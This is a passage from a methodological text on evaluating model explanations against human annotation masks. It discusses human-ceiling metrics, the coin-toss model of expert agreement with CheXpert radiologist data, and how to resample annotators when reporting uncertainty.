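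The ceiling also varies with the mask and the metric. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, measured this with a leave-one-annotator-out test, which treats one annotator's marks as a prediction and builds the reference mask from everyone else's. Their annotators marked hallucinated spans, which are passages of a language model's answer that the evidence does not support. Although the study is about span detection rather than explanations, its results are relevant to rationales because annotating those also involves marking parts of a text.

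The test used 154 answers with about 11 annotators each. It scored each annotator's marks against the majority mask and the union mask of the remaining annotators:

| Metric | Score against the majority | Score against the union |
|---|---|---|
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| Character IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 |
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

Character F1 is lower when one person's marks are compared with the union of ten others' marks than with the majority, because one person seldom marks everything the ten marked between them. Exact span F1 requires identical boundaries, so it is low even against the majority. In 22 percent of the pairs of annotators who both marked something but not exactly the same text, the two marked the same number of spans and one person's spans lay inside the other's, so they disagreed only about boundaries.

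Span Coverage F1, which Belikova and Rykov propose, accepts a predicted span if it lies entirely inside a reference span. A broad union mask contains most of what one person marks, so the score rises when that mask is the reference. But the metric is too lenient to use alone. When Belikova and Rykov cut predictions to single characters inside the reference spans, Span Coverage F1 was 1.000, while character F1 was 0.057.

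An explanation's score is therefore comparable with a human ceiling only if both use the same metric and the same kind of mask, built from the same number of annotators' marks. If an evaluator scores each annotator against the other two but scores the explanation against all three, the masks differ. Averaging the explanation's scores over the same leave-one-out masks used for the annotators avoids this.

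### Why experts can score poorly

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, argue that wide variation in the labels is enough to give even experts low scores. Their model treats an expert's answer as the toss of a biased coin. If a share *p* of the original annotators chose the majority label, a new expert also has a probability *p* of choosing it. The expected accuracy is then simply *p*. If a share *m* of the items is positive, the expected F1 (their estimate, calculated from the expected counts) is

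expected F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

An expert who marks each item correctly with probability *p* = 0.6 has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of getting at least 80 of 100 items right. When positive items are rare, as in highlighted text, where most words are unmarked, F1 can be low even if experts mostly agree. With *p* = 0.9 and one positive item in ten, expected F1 is 0.64.

Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. Five radiologists had labelled each X-ray for several findings, and three others supplied the answers to be scored. The table shows the accuracy of those three radiologists, grouped by how many of the original five agreed:

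| Finding | 3 of 5 agreed | 4 of 5 agreed | All 5 agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Lung opacity | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Support devices | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Expected by the model | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The same grouping changed how AI systems compared with radiologists. For support devices, Google's Gemini 3 had an F1 of 0.75 on X-rays with a three-to-two split, and the radiologists had 0.72. On the X-rays where all five agreed, Gemini 3 scored 0.76 and the radiologists 0.98. That gap is convincing because the unanimous group contains 345 X-rays, almost half of them positive. For cardiomegaly, Gemini 3 scored 0.35 on the unanimous X-rays and the radiologists 0.70, but only about six of those 162 X-rays are positive, so a few different answers could change the result considerably.

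Overall, the three radiologists' results support the main argument, but each assumption of the coin-toss model has weaknesses. One assumption is that the majority label is correct. If a distractor misleads the majority, an expert who notices the mistake and labels the case correctly gets a lower score. The model predicts agreement with other experts, which is the same as correctness only if the majority is correct.

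Another assumption is that the observed share *p* applies to a new expert. With few annotators, this share is often too high, because the majority is whichever side happened to get more votes. If experts are evenly divided on a finding, one side still gets at least three of five votes, and its share averages 0.69, although a new expert would agree with it only half the time. The table shows that the fit also varies by finding, with values from 0.73 to 0.90 where the model expects 0.80. When annotators are unanimous, the expected value is 0.97 because Elangovan and colleagues substituted it for 1, so the close match there partly reflects their choice of number.

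Elangovan and colleagues can't test this assumption with their mammography results. The dataset has no additional doctor to score, so they simulated one by drawing at random from the labels that had determined the reference. A doctor simulated this way necessarily matches the expected accuracy.

The model also assumes that decisions on different items are independent. This is doubtful for highlighted words, because people often mark whole phrases. If each decision covers a block of five words, 100 words contain only 20 separate decisions. The expected accuracy is still 0.6, but the chance of getting at least 80 words right rises from about 1 in 60,000 to about 1 in 20.

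Elangovan and colleagues extend the argument from experts to any classifier, stating that expected accuracy at *p* = 0.6 is 60 percent for both humans and machines. This is true of a system that answers like a randomly chosen expert, but a system can do better by predicting what most experts would say. If 60 percent of all radiologists would call a finding present, the answer "present" matches the majority of five radiologists 68 percent of the time, and almost always matches the majority of a very large group. This helps to explain a result from Richie and colleagues, in which models reached an F1 of 67 percent and humans reached 57 percent. Elangovan and colleagues attribute such results to chance variation, which is possible in a small sample, but a model that learns the majority view can have a lasting advantage.

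The same reasoning applies to explanations. Elangovan and colleagues expect the problem they describe to remain when soft labels replace a single correct answer. But a method that outputs graded scores can match a soft mask perfectly by giving a word 0.6 when 60 percent of annotators would mark it, which no single annotator can do with yes-or-no marks.

### Reporting the uncertainty

A bootstrap estimates how much a result might vary with a different sample by repeatedly drawing a new dataset from the existing one, with replacement, and recalculating the result. Redrawing only the posts treats the masks as fixed, so the margin of error leaves out variation from the choice of annotators. To include that variation, an evaluator can redraw both the posts and the annotators, rebuild the masks, and recalculate the difference between two explanation methods' scores on the same posts and masks.

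Redrawing annotators separately for each item makes the evidence for a difference between models look stronger than it is, because it ignores that a strict annotator is strict on every item. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used 350 conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. They compared two simulated models, one that answered like the raters and another with 30 percent of its answers randomly altered. With 5,000 ratings, 40 per conversation, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they redrew raters separately for each conversation and 0.045 when they used the same redrawn raters throughout.

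The effect was larger in a dataset of social media comments in which the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. Keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed to detect the difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. These simulations used ratings of whole texts, but annotators who highlight words also have lasting habits, such as marking long phrases or only single words.

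*Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026) uses a simpler procedure for 100 reports that two raters had annotated. Each of 500 rounds resamples the reports and picks one of the two raters at random for each report. The language model generally scored higher against the raters' consensus than against these single-rater references, as one would expect if the consensus removes some random errors, but the scores were similar for most variables. Because the procedure picks the rater separately for each report, it has the weakness that Pandita and colleagues describe.

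Resampling annotators works poorly when each post has only two or three, as in most rationale datasets. If an evaluator draws three annotators from three with replacement, the same person appears at least twice in seven of nine draws on average. That person then has at least two of the three votes, so their marks become the majority mask. Most of the redrawn scores therefore measure agreement with a single annotator, and they can be systematically lower than the score against the real majority mask.

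Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of annotator agreement, together with the number of items, the number of annotators and the share of positive items at each level. For methods P and Q, this would show that P does better on the clear posts and Q on the ambiguous ones, a difference lost in the average. An evaluator can do the same for single features by calculating AUROC only on words that either all or none of the annotators marked, and reporting the scores of the disputed words separately.

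The words that all annotators agree on are the best ones for comparing methods if errors are random, but they may be the worst if annotators make the same errors, because a striking distractor is the kind of word that everyone marks. Using only these words also removes the difficult cases, so a method that handles only obvious evidence may look as good as one that handles all of it.

Evaluators can also report results for several reference masks. Suppose two annotators mark *a*, *b* and *d*, and the third marks *a*, *b* and *c*. Against the majority mask, the method that ranks *d* above *c* scores 1 and the correct method scores 0.95. Both score 1 against the union mask, and the correct method scores higher against the third annotator's mask. These results show that which method scores higher depends entirely on whether *c* or *d* is relevant. Readers could not learn this from a single score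 or its margin of error.

Masks from separate groups with different instructions are even more informative, because people who follow the same instructions tend to make the same choices. Different instructions can lead to very different annotations. Prokhorov and Kalinin compared two sets of acne annotations, one with about 13 boxes per face and the other with about 27. Even if the larger set included every box in the smaller one, matching the larger set perfectly would give an F1 of only about 0.65 against the smaller.
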